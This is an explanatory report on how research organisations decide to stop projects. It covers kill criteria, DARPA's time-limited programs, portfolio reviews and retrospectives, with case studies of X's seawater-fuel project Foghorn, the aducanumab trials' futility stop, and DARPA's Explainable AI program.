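# Kill criteria and time-limited programs for moving research effort sooner

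## Why research continues after the case for it has weakened

Organisations that fund research have developed several ways to decide on time when to stop it. Before starting, some teams write down what result would make them stop. Some agencies, including DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US military, run programs that end on a fixed date. Others compare all their projects at set intervals, or publish accounts of what a line of work achieved. People who do or fund research on AI safety (keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) have their own reason to consider these methods, because the models being studied may be out of date within a year.

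Suppose a team of ten has spent two years on a method for catching false answers from a language model. One member then spends an afternoon training a standard classifier as a baseline, a simple method that any new one ought to beat, and it catches more false answers than the team's method does. A year later, seven of the ten are still working on the method. In a real case, Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a comparable result with sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, before reducing its work on them.

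### Where the year goes

The March result is a decisive finding, meaning it is strong enough that a team reasoning afresh would change what it works on. The researcher suspected a bug in the comparison, spent April looking for it, and told the team's leader in May. The team took two months just to notice the finding, even though nobody in the story hid it.

The team spent the summer arguing about what the result meant. Some thought the test questions might be too easy, or that the method might pull ahead on larger models. Each suggestion was sensible and took some weeks to check, and the team did not agree that the baseline was better until September. In November, when the annual plan was due, the leader decided to wind the method down. Until then, nobody had proposed anything else for ten people to do. After the decision, people still had to move to other work. Two had half-written papers,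 one maintained software that other groups had begun to use, and a grant that paid several salaries named the method in its title. By March, three had found other work.

A team can be slow to notice a finding, agree on what it means, decide what to do, or move people and money. These are separate delays, and fixing one may not shorten the others. Better reporting would have saved this team some of April and May but none of the winter.

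In a larger organisation the first delay is longer because findings have to pass up the hierarchy. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) recounts the view of the organisational researchers Barry Staw and Jerry Ross that people filter bad news about a project on its way up, since no one wants to deliver it. Staw and Ross wanted organisations to reward honest reporting as much as success. At the deciding stage, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, which can be rational for the manager even when it is irrational for the firm.

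### Staw's experiment, and what became of it

Another explanation is what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The idea goes back to *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played an executive at a company with falling earnings. After reading ten years of sales and profit figures for two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, each student had to give one of them an extra $10 million for research and development. The students were then told that five years had passed. Half learned that the division they chose had returned to profit while the other had declined, and the rest learned the reverse. They then had another $20 million, which they could split between the divisions as they liked.

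Staw also varied who made the first choice. About half the students made it themselves, and the others read that a different executive had made it. Students who had made the choice themselves put 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13 million) back into their original division after bad news, compared with 46.0 percent ($9.2 million) after good news. Students who had inherited a failing choice gave the division significantly less than those who had made it, but after good news it made no difference who had chosen. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) later described how people can often win back a loss by committing more, so each setback can lead to a larger stake than the last.

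Staw's finding that people reinvest most when they are responsible for a choice that has gone wrong became famous, but it has held up badly. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer put 96 people in that position, and they reinvested 46 percent, compared with 64.8 percent in Staw's study. Armstrong and colleagues, who report that replication, also obtained the original case materials from Staw and changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. All 365 of their participants had made the first choice themselves. In five of seven comparisons, participants who received bad news about that choice reinvested a smaller share than those who received good news. Across all seven, the averages were about 54 percent after bad news and 55 percent after good news.

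Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) replicated Staw's study more closely in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They translated his story into Polish and gave it to a sample 50% larger than his. Participants put more money into divisions that were doing well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. The study left out one step, in which Staw's responsible students wrote a short justification of their choice. Writing the justification might be what commits people, but Armstrong and colleagues had kept that step and also found no escalation.

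Other results are more favorable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for his findings on responsibility. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) tested the idea with the standard methods of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they had made the investment themselves. An older study of 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), concluded that responsibility and bad outcomes contribute to escalation but are not necessary for it. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one mixed result and one failure for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

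It seems that people sometimes escalate their commitment to a failing project, that the effect is smaller or more conditional than textbooks suggest, and that nobody has established the conditions. Some more recent work suggests causes other than personal guilt about a choice. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments by Lee and others in which people escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals they had been assigned, and least for goals they had inherited. Responsibility did not explain the pattern. The paper also draws on a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and others for the importance of anticipated regret, the wish to avoid having been wrong. The preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* examined a situation closer to life in a research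 group than a student answering a questionnaire alone. Participants persisted more when a partner had invested effort, and still more when they believed the partner could see their decision.

Almost all of this evidence comes from short exercises with imaginary money. Dunegan and colleagues used a more realistic group, 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The participants read that their division had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a client who now looked likely to buy elsewhere. They could save the remaining $40,000, or spend it for a 20 percent chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. For someone who goes by the average, saving is the right answer, because the chance is worth $20,000, half of what it costs. The experiment gave conditional support to one remedy, handing the later decision to someone who did not make the first. Reassuring managers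 that their original decision had been reasonable did not help. However, Armstrong and colleagues cite the same experiment as one that found no escalation bias.

The case for measures that force a decision therefore should not rest on this bias alone, because the team with the losing method would have lost most of its year even if all ten members had reasoned well.

### When continuing is the right decision

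Armstrong and colleagues have a deeper complaint about the original experiment: Staw never gave his students enough information to know which division deserved the money. The textbook rule is to ignore what one has already spent and put the next dollar where it will earn most from now on, and a division in trouble might be exactly the place. Białek and colleagues reply in effect that whoever made the earlier decision should not matter to that sum. Even this is less simple than it sounds, since a student who picked a division presumably thought well of it, and may reasonably go on thinking somewhat well of it after a bad report. (That would predict a gap between choosers and inheritors after good news too, and Staw found none.)

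In research there are at least three respectable reasons to carry on.

A team may continue because its skills and tools are often specific to the work. The salaries of the past two years are gone whatever the team does next, but the team still has what it learned, and much of that may be useless on another problem. If ten people need six months to become as useful elsewhere as they are now, switching takes five person-years, and the new project has to be better by more than that. However, this argument for staying gets stronger every year regardless of results, because people who stay become more specialised, so a team that accepts it once can expect to hear it again.

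Early results are also noisy. Suppose a method has an even chance of being better than its baseline, and that a better method would lose a first comparison 30 percent of the time, through bad settings or an unlucky choice of test, while a worse one would lose 80 percent of the time. After one loss, the chance that the method is better falls from 50 to about 27 percent. After a second, independent loss, it falls to about 12 percent. These figures are made up, but they show why the summer of checking was not foolish, since a single loss left real doubt that a second would have mostly removed. The team had not, however, agreed on how many losses would be enough to stop. Research may also require a long wait. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a decision maker who expects revenue to lag behind costs can reasonably ignore early financial losses, and that such a lag is more plausible for research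 and development than for advertising.

Finally, a project can be worth continuing for what it may reveal, even when it will probably fail. Suppose six more months of work would cost $300,000 and end in a decisive test. The method has a one in ten chance of passing, and a working method would be worth $5 million. The expected gain is $500,000, which exceeds the cost, so the team should run the test even though it will probably have nothing to show for the money. This reasoning holds only if the test really is decisive and the team stops when the method fails. Otherwise, the team could use the same argument six months later to justify spending another $300,000.

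### Four devices

A kill criterion is a condition that a team sets before starting work. If the work meets it (or fails to meet it) by a stated date, the team ends the project or cuts it sharply. The team in the example might have written, "If by 1 June our method does not catch more false answers than a classifier one person can train in a day, we stop." This mostly shortens the second delay, agreement on what a finding means. The team still argues about whether the test is fair, but does so before anyone knows whom the result will favour. The date also helps with noticing, because someone has to train the classifier by June. A kill criterion does little to help people find other work once the project ends.

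A time-limited program is a set of projects with a fixed end date, after which funding stops unless someone makes a new case for it. The program manager designs the program, chooses the projects and can change or end them along the way, often using go/no-go milestones, which are measurable targets at the end of a funding phase on which the next phase's funding depends. Because the work ends by default, putting off the decision doesn't prolong it, as it would in an ordinary project. This shortens the third delay. It also shortens the fourth, because everyone knows from the start when contracts end and can look for their next project before the current one closes. Between milestones, however, people can overlook a decisive finding as easily as in any other project.

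Portfolio reviews, which are scheduled comparisons of all current projects with one another and with other uses of the money or staff, also act on the deciding stage. Staw's students made a similar comparison when they divided a sum between two divisions. The leader in the example had only one project to consider and no set occasion to consider it until November. It is much easier to answer yes to "is this still worth doing?" than to "is this better than the other thing these people could do?" A review that finds a real alternative also gives people something else to work on. The time saved depends on how often reviews happen, since waiting for an annual review can itself add most of a year.

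A retrospective is an account, published by a team or a funder at the end of a project, of what a line of work was meant to achieve, what it achieved and what changed as a result. It usually comes too late to help the project it describes, but it shortens delays for others. A second laboratory working on the same method could read in one afternoon what the first team took from March to September to notice and agree on, and a funder could ask every applicant who proposes the method how they would respond to the retrospective.

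### False stops and late stops

Any device that makes stopping easier will sometimes end a project that would have succeeded, which this report calls a false stop. A late stop means continuing a project after the available evidence already favoured ending it. Whether a stop was late depends on what people knew at the time. A careful decision on good evidence can still be a false stop, because that depends on what would have happened had the project continued. Nor is a project that eventually fails always a late stop. The $300,000 test above was worth running even though it fails nine times out of ten.

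Nickel and colleagues make a similar distinction between commission errors (pursuing projects that go on to fail) and omission errors (passing over promising projects or abandoning them too soon). They cite rates of commission error from 40 to over 80 percent in particular industries. They give no range for omission errors, which they say are harder to quantify because firms often recognise them only in hindsight, when a competitor succeeds or the market shifts. In basic research, there may be no competitor whose success would reveal the mistake.

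People also overcorrect. In two experiments with 302 participants, Nickel and colleagues found that innovation managers who had made an omission error (dropping a project that would have succeeded) expected more regret about dropping the next project, and those inclined to look for gains then put more into it although it was failing. Managers who had made a commission error (continuing a project that failed) expected to regret keeping the next project and put less into it, unless they were strongly concerned with avoiding losses. An organisation may therefore respond to one error by making the other.

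The number of late stops worth accepting to avoid one false stop depends on how rare and how valuable successes are. The records for estimating this are uneven, because late stops leave budgets and staff lists while false stops mostly leave nothing. An organisation that learns only from the errors it can count will find a reason to stop sooner every year, whether or not it is also ending work that would have succeeded.

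## Stopping rules written in advance: a fuel project at X and an Alzheimer's drug trial

In the summer of 2013, a staff member at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, read a paper by Matthew Eisaman on making fuel from seawater. The sea absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and holds most of it as bicarbonate. Eisaman described a way to extract it as a gas, which could be combined with hydrogen to make a liquid fuel. A car burning that fuel would release only carbon dioxide that the sea had absorbed from the air. X assigned a team to the idea, and Eisaman took leave from his job to join it. They called the project Foghorn.

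The team set its kill criterion at the start. It would stop if it could not get the cost of making the fuel down to $5 a gallon within five years. Kathy Hannun, who led the project and appears in press reports from the time as Kathy Cooper, explains the arithmetic in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (Hannun, 2016). In the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, a fuel could compete with gasoline at $8 a gallon, and distribution, marketing and profit would take about $3 of that.

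The team found it easier to make the fuel than to make it cheaply. *Foghorn*, an unsigned online account that looks like a copy of X's old project page, describes a prototype that produced methanol from seawater. The team then had to build several more prototypes to protect the membranes that extracted the carbon dioxide from minerals that built up on them. According to Hannun, about half of the team's work went into estimating costs. A chemical engineer who had modelled oil refineries made sure that the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overhead, which the others would have had to guess. *Foghorn* reports that by August 2015 the team could see a way to make fuel for $8 to $16 a gallon, but still needed cheap hydrogen. The most promising method of making hydrogen, which used electricity to split steam, looked more than five years away.

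Astro Teller, who runs X, later recalled at a conference that the team had first expected a cost of $5 to $6 a gallon, but that after two years the figure looked closer to $15, as Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change* reports. Gasoline had meanwhile fallen to around $3. Foghorn ended at a staff meeting in January 2016, and everyone on the team received a bonus, according to The New York Times' *They Promised Us Jet Packs. They Promised the Bosses Profit* (2016). Hannun, who had recommended ending it, told the newspaper she thought the team could still reach $5 a gallon, but that it would take 15 to 20 years.

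### Why the criterion needs a date

If Foghorn's kill criterion had set a price but no date, its team could have made a respectable case for continuing into the 2030s, since the project's leader still believed in the target. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, recommends that a kill criterion contain both a state and a date. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives her formula: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit."

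Stopping rules can easily omit a deadline. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a guide based on Duke's book *Quit*, offers two examples. One is to keep developing a product unless it misses certain benchmarks within two months. The other is to pursue a sales lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room", which sets no deadline, so a hopeful salesperson could keep trying for years.

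Move, another project at X, went wrong in a similar way. It developed robots for moving goods, and X ended it weeks before it was due to reach its first customers. Eugénie Rives, who led the project, recalls in *Moonshot Compost* (Rives, 2022) that she knew the team was not on track for the "radical breakthrough" X expected, but carried on because she had faith in the team. She mentions no number or date for deciding when to give up on the breakthrough.

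The Foghorn team stopped after two of its five years, because its cost model suggested it was unlikely to reach $5 by the deadline. The criterion gave the team one number to argue about, but a criterion like this depends on a forecast, and someone has to decide when the forecast is bad enough to stop. Hannun had expected ending the project to be emotionally hard, but she found it even harder to know when to call a flaw fatal, because there was always a slim chance that a breakthrough was close.

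The exact wording of the target can matter too. In Hannun's account, the target is a production cost of $5 within five years. In the unsigned account, it is $8, with a path to $5 within five years. In August 2015 the low end of the cost estimate was $8, so under the second wording an optimist could have said the project was still on course. The difference probably didn't matter here, since the team had no cheap hydrogen either way, but it could decide a closer case.

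A fixed number can also go out of date. Foghorn's team based its $5 target on fuel prices at the start, and then the price of gasoline fell. If the estimate had come in at $4.90, the project would have met the target but might still have had few buyers. The Wharton guide recommends setting times in advance to redo the whole comparison of costs and benefits. These reviews would reveal a change in the market, but they would also give a team in trouble a regular chance to revise its target. To limit this, the team could be free to tighten the criterion at a review but need approval from someone outside the team to loosen it.

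### What Foghorn left behind

Hannun wrote in December 2016 that the team would publish its technical results. X's *The Foghorn Collection* dates the publication to 2016. But the main paper on costs, *Indirect ocean capture of atmospheric CO2* by Eisaman, Rivest and colleagues, came out in March 2018, more than two years after the project ended. It estimates the cost of removing carbon dioxide through seawater at $604 per metric ton, or $373 in the best case. Both figures assume a facility that shares a site with a desalination plant.

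Those figures help show how far away the target was. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so making a gallon of sea fuel would require roughly that much. At $604 a ton, the carbon dioxide alone would cost about $5.40, exceeding the $5 budget before the cost of hydrogen. At $373 a ton, it would cost about $3.30. The comparison is rough because the paper gives the cost of emissions avoided, and a fuel plant would have somewhat different costs. Still, it is more useful to another laboratory than knowing only that Foghorn was too expensive, because it shows what would have to become cheaper and by how much.

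Rives writes that Foghorn's findings contributed to two later energy projects at X, one of which X also ended, and helped former team members start Ebb Carbon, a carbon removal company. Hannun went on to lead a geothermal heating project that became an independent company. X has told this story many times, and Hohne (2021), in *Quitting = optimism?*, an X newsletter, refers readers to a Harvard Business School case study of it. Almost everything known about the decision comes from X or its staff, who would naturally choose to tell a story that ended well. The case shows that a team can follow its own kill criterion, but it is little evidence of how often teams do.

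### Attempting the hardest part first

A kill criterion is more useful if the team can find out early whether the project will meet it. Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, asks how to divide time and money between teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare, the hard part, and building the pedestal it will stand on, the easy part. He would spend nothing on the pedestal. He thinks people build it first anyway because their boss will eventually ask for an update and they want something to show. Foghorn's hard part was cost, and its chemistry was the easier part.

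Duke adds that spending money on the pedestal escalates commitment, which makes it harder to quit later. But doing the hard step first would be good advice even for a team without that tendency. Suppose a project needs a hard step that costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of working, and an easy step that costs $2 million and is sure to work. The project has the same chance of success in either order, but a team that takes the easy step first always spends $3 million. A team that starts with the hard step spends $1 million and goes on to the easy step only one time in ten, so it spends $1.2 million on average.

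Starting with the hardest step isn't always best, because that step may also be the most expensive. Suppose instead that the hard step costs $10 million and another step costs $500,000 and fails one time in five. Starting with the hard step costs about $10.05 million on average, while starting with the cheaper one costs $8.5 million. The first step should be the one with the highest chance of failure per dollar spent, which is very often the hard one. Foghorn's team also needed a working prototype before it could estimate the cost of running one, so it had to do some of the easier work to learn about the hard part.

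Teller's point about the boss may be the more important one for research groups. A team that spends six months on a hard problem and fails has less to show at its next review than a team that spent the time building software. Anyone who wants a team to start with the hard part has to accept a failed attempt as progress.

### Do people obey the rules they set?

Besides asking for kill criteria, X rewarded teams that ended their projects. In the Stanford talk *Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots*, Teller (2016) described bringing these teams on stage, giving them bonuses and telling them to take a vacation before choosing something new. He argued that telling people to fail fast does nothing if they expect to lose their staff and their promotion for doing so. He also wanted the team to decide for itself. When he was temporarily running one struggling project, he asked roughly 30 of its members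 who would give it the next eighteen years of their lives. Nobody raised a hand, and three hours later they told him that they should stop.

Foghorn's team also had the bonuses and the applause, so it is hard to know how much the written criterion contributed. Experiments can separate these influences. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to bad news about a losing course of action. Three methods worked better than asking people to outline the advantages and disadvantages of each option. In one, participants set minimum targets in advance, on the understanding that missing them would mean a change of policy. In another, the researchers made a bad outcome less threatening, which is roughly what X's bonuses do. In the third, participants expected others to judge them on how they had made the decision, whatever the result.

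According to FORRT's atlas of replications, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried in 2021 to replicate the finding about judging people on their process. They copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then tried a stronger version, and did not find the effect either time. Their study concerned accountability, so the finding about minimum targets may or may not replicate.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) challenges the finding about targets more directly. It describes controlled experiments in which senior executives, a more convincing group than students, had to decide whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives were strongly inclined to keep it. They also misread the figures and saw the launch as more successful than it was. The researchers tested five remedies. Better information did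 not help much. Neither did letting the executives commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own, which contradicts Simonson and Staw.

A stopping rule from outside did help, and also reduced misreading of the figures. Bringing in a new person to make the decision worked about as well, or slightly better. Boulding and colleagues suggest that managers in a complicated situation have trouble writing an accurate rule for themselves. If they are right, the problem is more that managers write poor rules than that they are unwilling to follow them. For example, a manager who sets the bar too low can follow the rule and still continue a project that should be stopped.

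That fits Foghorn fairly well. The team set its own criterion, but it took the number from the price of fuel in Scandinavia, which it could not influence, and an outsider to the technology checked the costs. A research group could similarly ask a colleague on another project to propose the threshold, or take it from the best result a rival method has achieved.

The evidence for bringing in a new decision-maker is a little broader. It includes the engineering-firm experiment by Dunegan and colleagues and a 1997 study of banks, in which Staw, Barsade and Koput concluded that turnover among top managers made it easier to back away from bad commitments. In research, though, the person who knows least about the original choice usually also knows least about the work, and may stop a project because they cannot see why a disappointing result was to be expected at that stage. It may therefore be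 better for the newcomer to apply a rule that the experts wrote earlier than to restart the argument.

### How a trial calculates its chances

Large clinical trials already work this way. Before a trial begins, statisticians write down when an independent committee will look at the results and what would justify stopping. During these reviews, the company and the doctors still do not know who is getting the drug. If success has become too unlikely, the committee can recommend stopping for futility, which spares patients a treatment that probably does not help them and saves a great deal of money.

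Many futility rules use conditional power, the chance that the trial will end in success given the results so far and some assumption about the results still to come. The calculation starts from a Z-score, which is the difference between the drug and the placebo divided by the uncertainty in that difference. By the usual standard, a trial succeeds if its final Z-score is above 1.96. The formula is

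conditional power = Φ((B + θ(1−t) − z)/√(1−t))

Here t is the share of the data collected so far and z is the final threshold, 1.96. B is the current Z-score multiplied by √t, which puts the results so far on the same scale as the final score. θ is the drug's assumed effect, written as the Z-score a complete trial would produce on average. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50 percent.

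B is the trial's score so far, and the remaining data should add θ(1−t) on average, so the best guess at the final score is B + θ(1−t). Subtracting z gives how far that guess lies above or below the threshold. Dividing by √(1−t), the standard deviation of what the remaining data will add, shows how large that gap is compared with chance variation.

A trial that is halfway through with a Z-score of 0.5 has a B of 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. Suppose the designers planned for a drug with θ = 3.24, which would give the complete trial a 90 percent chance of success. If the drug is that good, the second half should add 1.62, for an expected final score of about 1.97. That is almost exactly on the threshold, so the conditional power is about 51 percent. But the results so far suggest a much weaker drug, with a θ of about 0.71. If the second half follows the same trend, the expected final score is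 also about 0.71, and the conditional power is about 4 percent.

The same data can give a chance of 51 percent or 4 percent, depending on the assumption. Both assumptions are defensible, but using the designers' effect means disregarding the poor results so far, and using the current trend means relying too heavily on noisy data from the first half. A committee that chose between them after seeing the data could justify almost any decision, so the rule has to set both the assumption and the threshold in advance.

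Once the assumption is fixed, one can also calculate in advance how often the rule will be wrong, which is rarely possible for a research project. Suppose the rule is to stop halfway if conditional power under the current trend is below 20 percent. In the trial above, that means stopping if the halfway Z-score is below about 0.97. If the drug does nothing, the rule ends about 83 percent of trials at the halfway point. If the drug is as good as the designers hoped, the rule ends about 9 percent, and roughly half of those would have gone on to succeed, so it wrongly stops about one in twenty trials of a good drug. A company that thinks this is too many can lower the 20 percent threshold, but it will then continue more trials of useless drugs past the halfway point.

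### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 the American company Biogen, which was developing the drug with Eisai of Japan, began two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Together they enrolled about 3,300 people with early Alzheimer's. Participants received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months, and the main measure was how far they declined on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning.

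The plan included a futility analysis once about half of the participants had had time to complete the 18 months, with a threshold of 20 percent conditional power. To predict the remaining results, the statisticians pooled the two trials and assumed that the drug had the same effect in both. This was a natural assumption for identical trials, and pooling doubled the data, which makes an estimate less noisy. Conditional power, calculated from data up to December 2018, was below the threshold, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping both trials.

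Participants had continued treatment while the analysis was under way, so Biogen had about three more months of data. In October 2019 it announced that EMERGE had succeeded. In the final analysis, people on the high dose in EMERGE declined about 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the scale. In ENGAGE, people on the high dose declined about 2 percent more than those on placebo.

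Pooling works badly when two trials disagree like this. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two trials of equal size are halfway through, one with a Z-score of 1.5 and the other with −0.7. If the better trial continues on its own trend, its conditional power is 59 percent. If its second half follows the average of the two trends, that falls to 19 percent, just under the threshold. The other trial has almost no chance either way. Pooling would therefore stop both trials, even though the better one would have continued if judged on its own results.

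Biogen attributed the disagreement to a 2017 protocol change. The change allowed carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's to receive the full high dose instead of a lower maximum, and EMERGE had enrolled more of its participants late enough to benefit. If that explanation was right, later participants were getting a stronger treatment than earlier ones, and a forecast based on the first half of either trial would have been too pessimistic. The neurologist David Knopman and two colleagues were unconvinced because Biogen had looked for the explanation after seeing the results. They thought only another trial could test it.

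The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the question to its outside advisers in November 2020. Ten of the eleven voted against treating EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency's statistical reviewer also opposed approval. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, based on an indirect measure, the removal of amyloid. This type of approval requires the company to run another trial to confirm a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned. The next year Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, limited its coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It attributed the decision to its priorities, not to concerns about safety or effectiveness.

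The people running these trials followed nearly all the advice that can be drawn from the experiments on stopping rules. They fixed the threshold and the assumption in advance, and stopped when the number fell below the threshold. People then argued about whether the two trials were similar enough to pool. Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't ensure that the model used to calculate the number is correct. The designers could have simulated beforehand what the rule would do if the trials disagreed, which would have exposed the problem before anyone had a stake in the answer.

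The rule also didn't cover what to do if later data undermined the decision to stop. In many research projects, some results arrive after that decision, and the people who ran the project have a strong incentive to search them for good news. For a company with a possible Alzheimer's drug, billions of dollars are at stake. A team should still consider late results, but it could write down in advance which ones would reopen the decision, and require a new test before the work resumes in full.

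It remains unclear whether the March 2019 decision to end EMERGE and ENGAGE was a false stop. Lecanemab, another amyloid antibody from Eisai and Biogen, slowed decline by 27 percent in a trial reported in 2022, which makes the EMERGE result easier to believe. But neither EMERGE nor ENGAGE ran to completion, and Biogen ended the trial meant to settle the question before that trial produced a result.

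## DARPA: programs that end by default

A DARPA program stops even if nobody acts, because the contracts that fund it run out on a fixed date, whereas a kill criterion has no effect until somebody applies it. The US government founded DARPA in 1958. The agency has no laboratory of its own, and its program managers choose problems and pay companies and universities to work on them for a few years.

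### From pitch to hand-over

In Statecraft's interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, who managed programs at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, explains how a program begins. Applicants for the program manager job pitch a program, though Elliott estimates that nine times out of ten they end up running a modified version or something else. Once at the agency, a manager develops an idea into a program and pitches it to the leadership.

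George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s, left a list of questions for managers to answer when they pitch a program. What is the manager trying to do, stated without jargon? How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice? What is new in the approach, and why should it work? Who will care if it does? What are the risks, how much will it cost, and how long will it take? What midterm and final exams would show whether the program is succeeding? A manager who describes the midterm exam before choosing any teams has written something close to a kill criterion, but the last question doesn't cover the pass mark or what happens to a team that misses it.

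If the leadership approves, the manager gets a budget and calls for proposals. In Elliott's program on teamwork, for example, one group of researchers worked on AI systems that could coach a small team of people, another supplied the psychology, and a third ran the experiments. A manager often funds several teams with different approaches to the same problem, so that each team can try to beat the others' results.

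A typical contract commits DARPA to a first phase and lists the later ones as options. At the end of each phase, the manager compares each team's results with its go/no-go milestone, and DARPA can drop a team simply by not exercising the next option. Between milestones, Elliott's researchers met every six months, sometimes 200 at a time, and he spent whole days at their laboratories going through the details. He also briefed his superiors about once a year. When the program ends, a branch of the armed forces, a company or another laboratory may take over the results, but it has to fund that itself.

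This arrangement makes it hard for a program to continue out of inertia. DARPA's *Program Managers* gives a manager's typical stay as less than five years, so the person most attached to a program will soon leave. The researchers work for other organisations, so DARPA does not have to dismiss or retrain them when the work stops. A manager who wants to continue past the end date has to propose a new program, which competes with everything else the agency could fund.

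### Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

In August 2016 David Gunning, a DARPA program manager, briefed possible bidders on a program called Explainable AI (XAI). Neural networks had become very good at recognising images and playing games, but the people relying on them could not tell why a network gave a particular answer. Gunning wanted systems that performed well and could also explain their decisions to users such as intelligence analysts and drone operators. He expected to fund 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each (Gunning 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). DARPA chose 11, which at those rates would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

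The teams followed three broad strategies. Some changed how a neural network learns so that its internal features matched things people can name. Others built models with a simpler structure. Still others treated a finished model as a black box and inferred an explanation from how it responded to different inputs. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation good. The program also paid for a review of earlier research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), which has a bibliography of about 60 pages.

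The first phase lasted 18 months from May 2017, and each team tested its system on a problem of its own choosing. The second phase lasted 30 months and included two more rounds of evaluation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the experiments as independent evaluator, and Gunning and Aha describe them in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Participants did a task with the help of an AI system that gave full explanations, partial explanations or none. Others used a leading system that could not give explanations, to show whether making a system explainable had made it perform worse. The researchers asked participants whether they liked the explanations, and measured whether they could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and knew when to trust it.

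The milestones in Gunning's plan were less demanding than these experiments. Teams had to demonstrate their systems by certain dates and deliver software at the end, but they didn't have to reach a particular score. A team could have met every milestone with explanations that helped nobody, unless its own contract was stricter.

Two requirements also seem to have loosened. Under the 2016 plan, the psychology team was to deliver a computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, this had become a theoretical model. The 2016 plan also had every team work on common test problems in the second phase, but these do not appear in the 2019 schedule. Both changes may have been sensible, but teams that work on different problems are harder to rank, which makes it harder to decide which ones to drop.

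A stricter milestone might have required that, after 18 months, a team's explanations raise the share of users who could predict the system's behaviour by 20 percentage points. Suppose that half of users predict correctly without explanations, and that each team tests 50 people with explanations and 50 without. Chance alone would typically move the measured gap by about 10 points, so a team whose explanations produced a true 20-point gain would fail half the time. With a pass mark of 10 points, that team would pass about 85 percent of the time, but a team whose explanations had no effect would also pass about 16 percent of the time. With 200 people in each group and the same 10-point pass mark, those figures would be about 98 and 2 percent. A manager therefore has to choose the pass mark and the size of the test together, and budget for a test of that size.

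### What the XAI teams learned

As the program ended, one of the 11 teams published its own account, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team had trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The AI played well, sometimes turning away from an enemy at the last moment. The researchers tried to explain such moves by working out what the AI would have done if the enemy had not been there, but the explanations made no sense.

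After much debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the player. They removed enemies, moved the player to other parts of the board and marked some of the board as already covered. Its score plummeted each time. The player had memorised good moves for the situations it met in training, so there was no general reason behind its moves to explain.

The team acted on this decisive finding within the program. It compared several training methods to see which produced players that coped with change, and moved to a small battle in the game StarCraft II. In the final experiment, participants could command all their soldiers or hand half of them to an AI helper. The researchers had built the helper to fail in particular situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who saw the explanations understood better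 when the helper would fail, and they scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement before participants saw the explanations.

The experiment was a favourable test, because a failure that follows one simple rule is much easier to explain than most failures of real systems. The experimenters also went through the explanations with participants and had them read some aloud. Even so, some participants rejected correct explanations because no human would have failed in that way.

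In a 2021 retrospective on the whole program, Gunning and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help, and explanations that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong. The managers had initially expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but found that training a system to explain itself could make it more accurate. They found no single method that suited every user and purpose. Anyone planning a similar study could use these findings to choose hard tasks and include cases where the system fails.

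### Where the researchers went next

XAI ended in 2021 because its scheduled time was up, and DARPA could spend the money on something else. This does not mean the researchers changed direction. Druce and colleagues ended their account with a list of further work on explanations. Outside the program, companies were funding their own interpretability research, including the Google DeepMind team's, though much of it serves people who build models more than people who use them.

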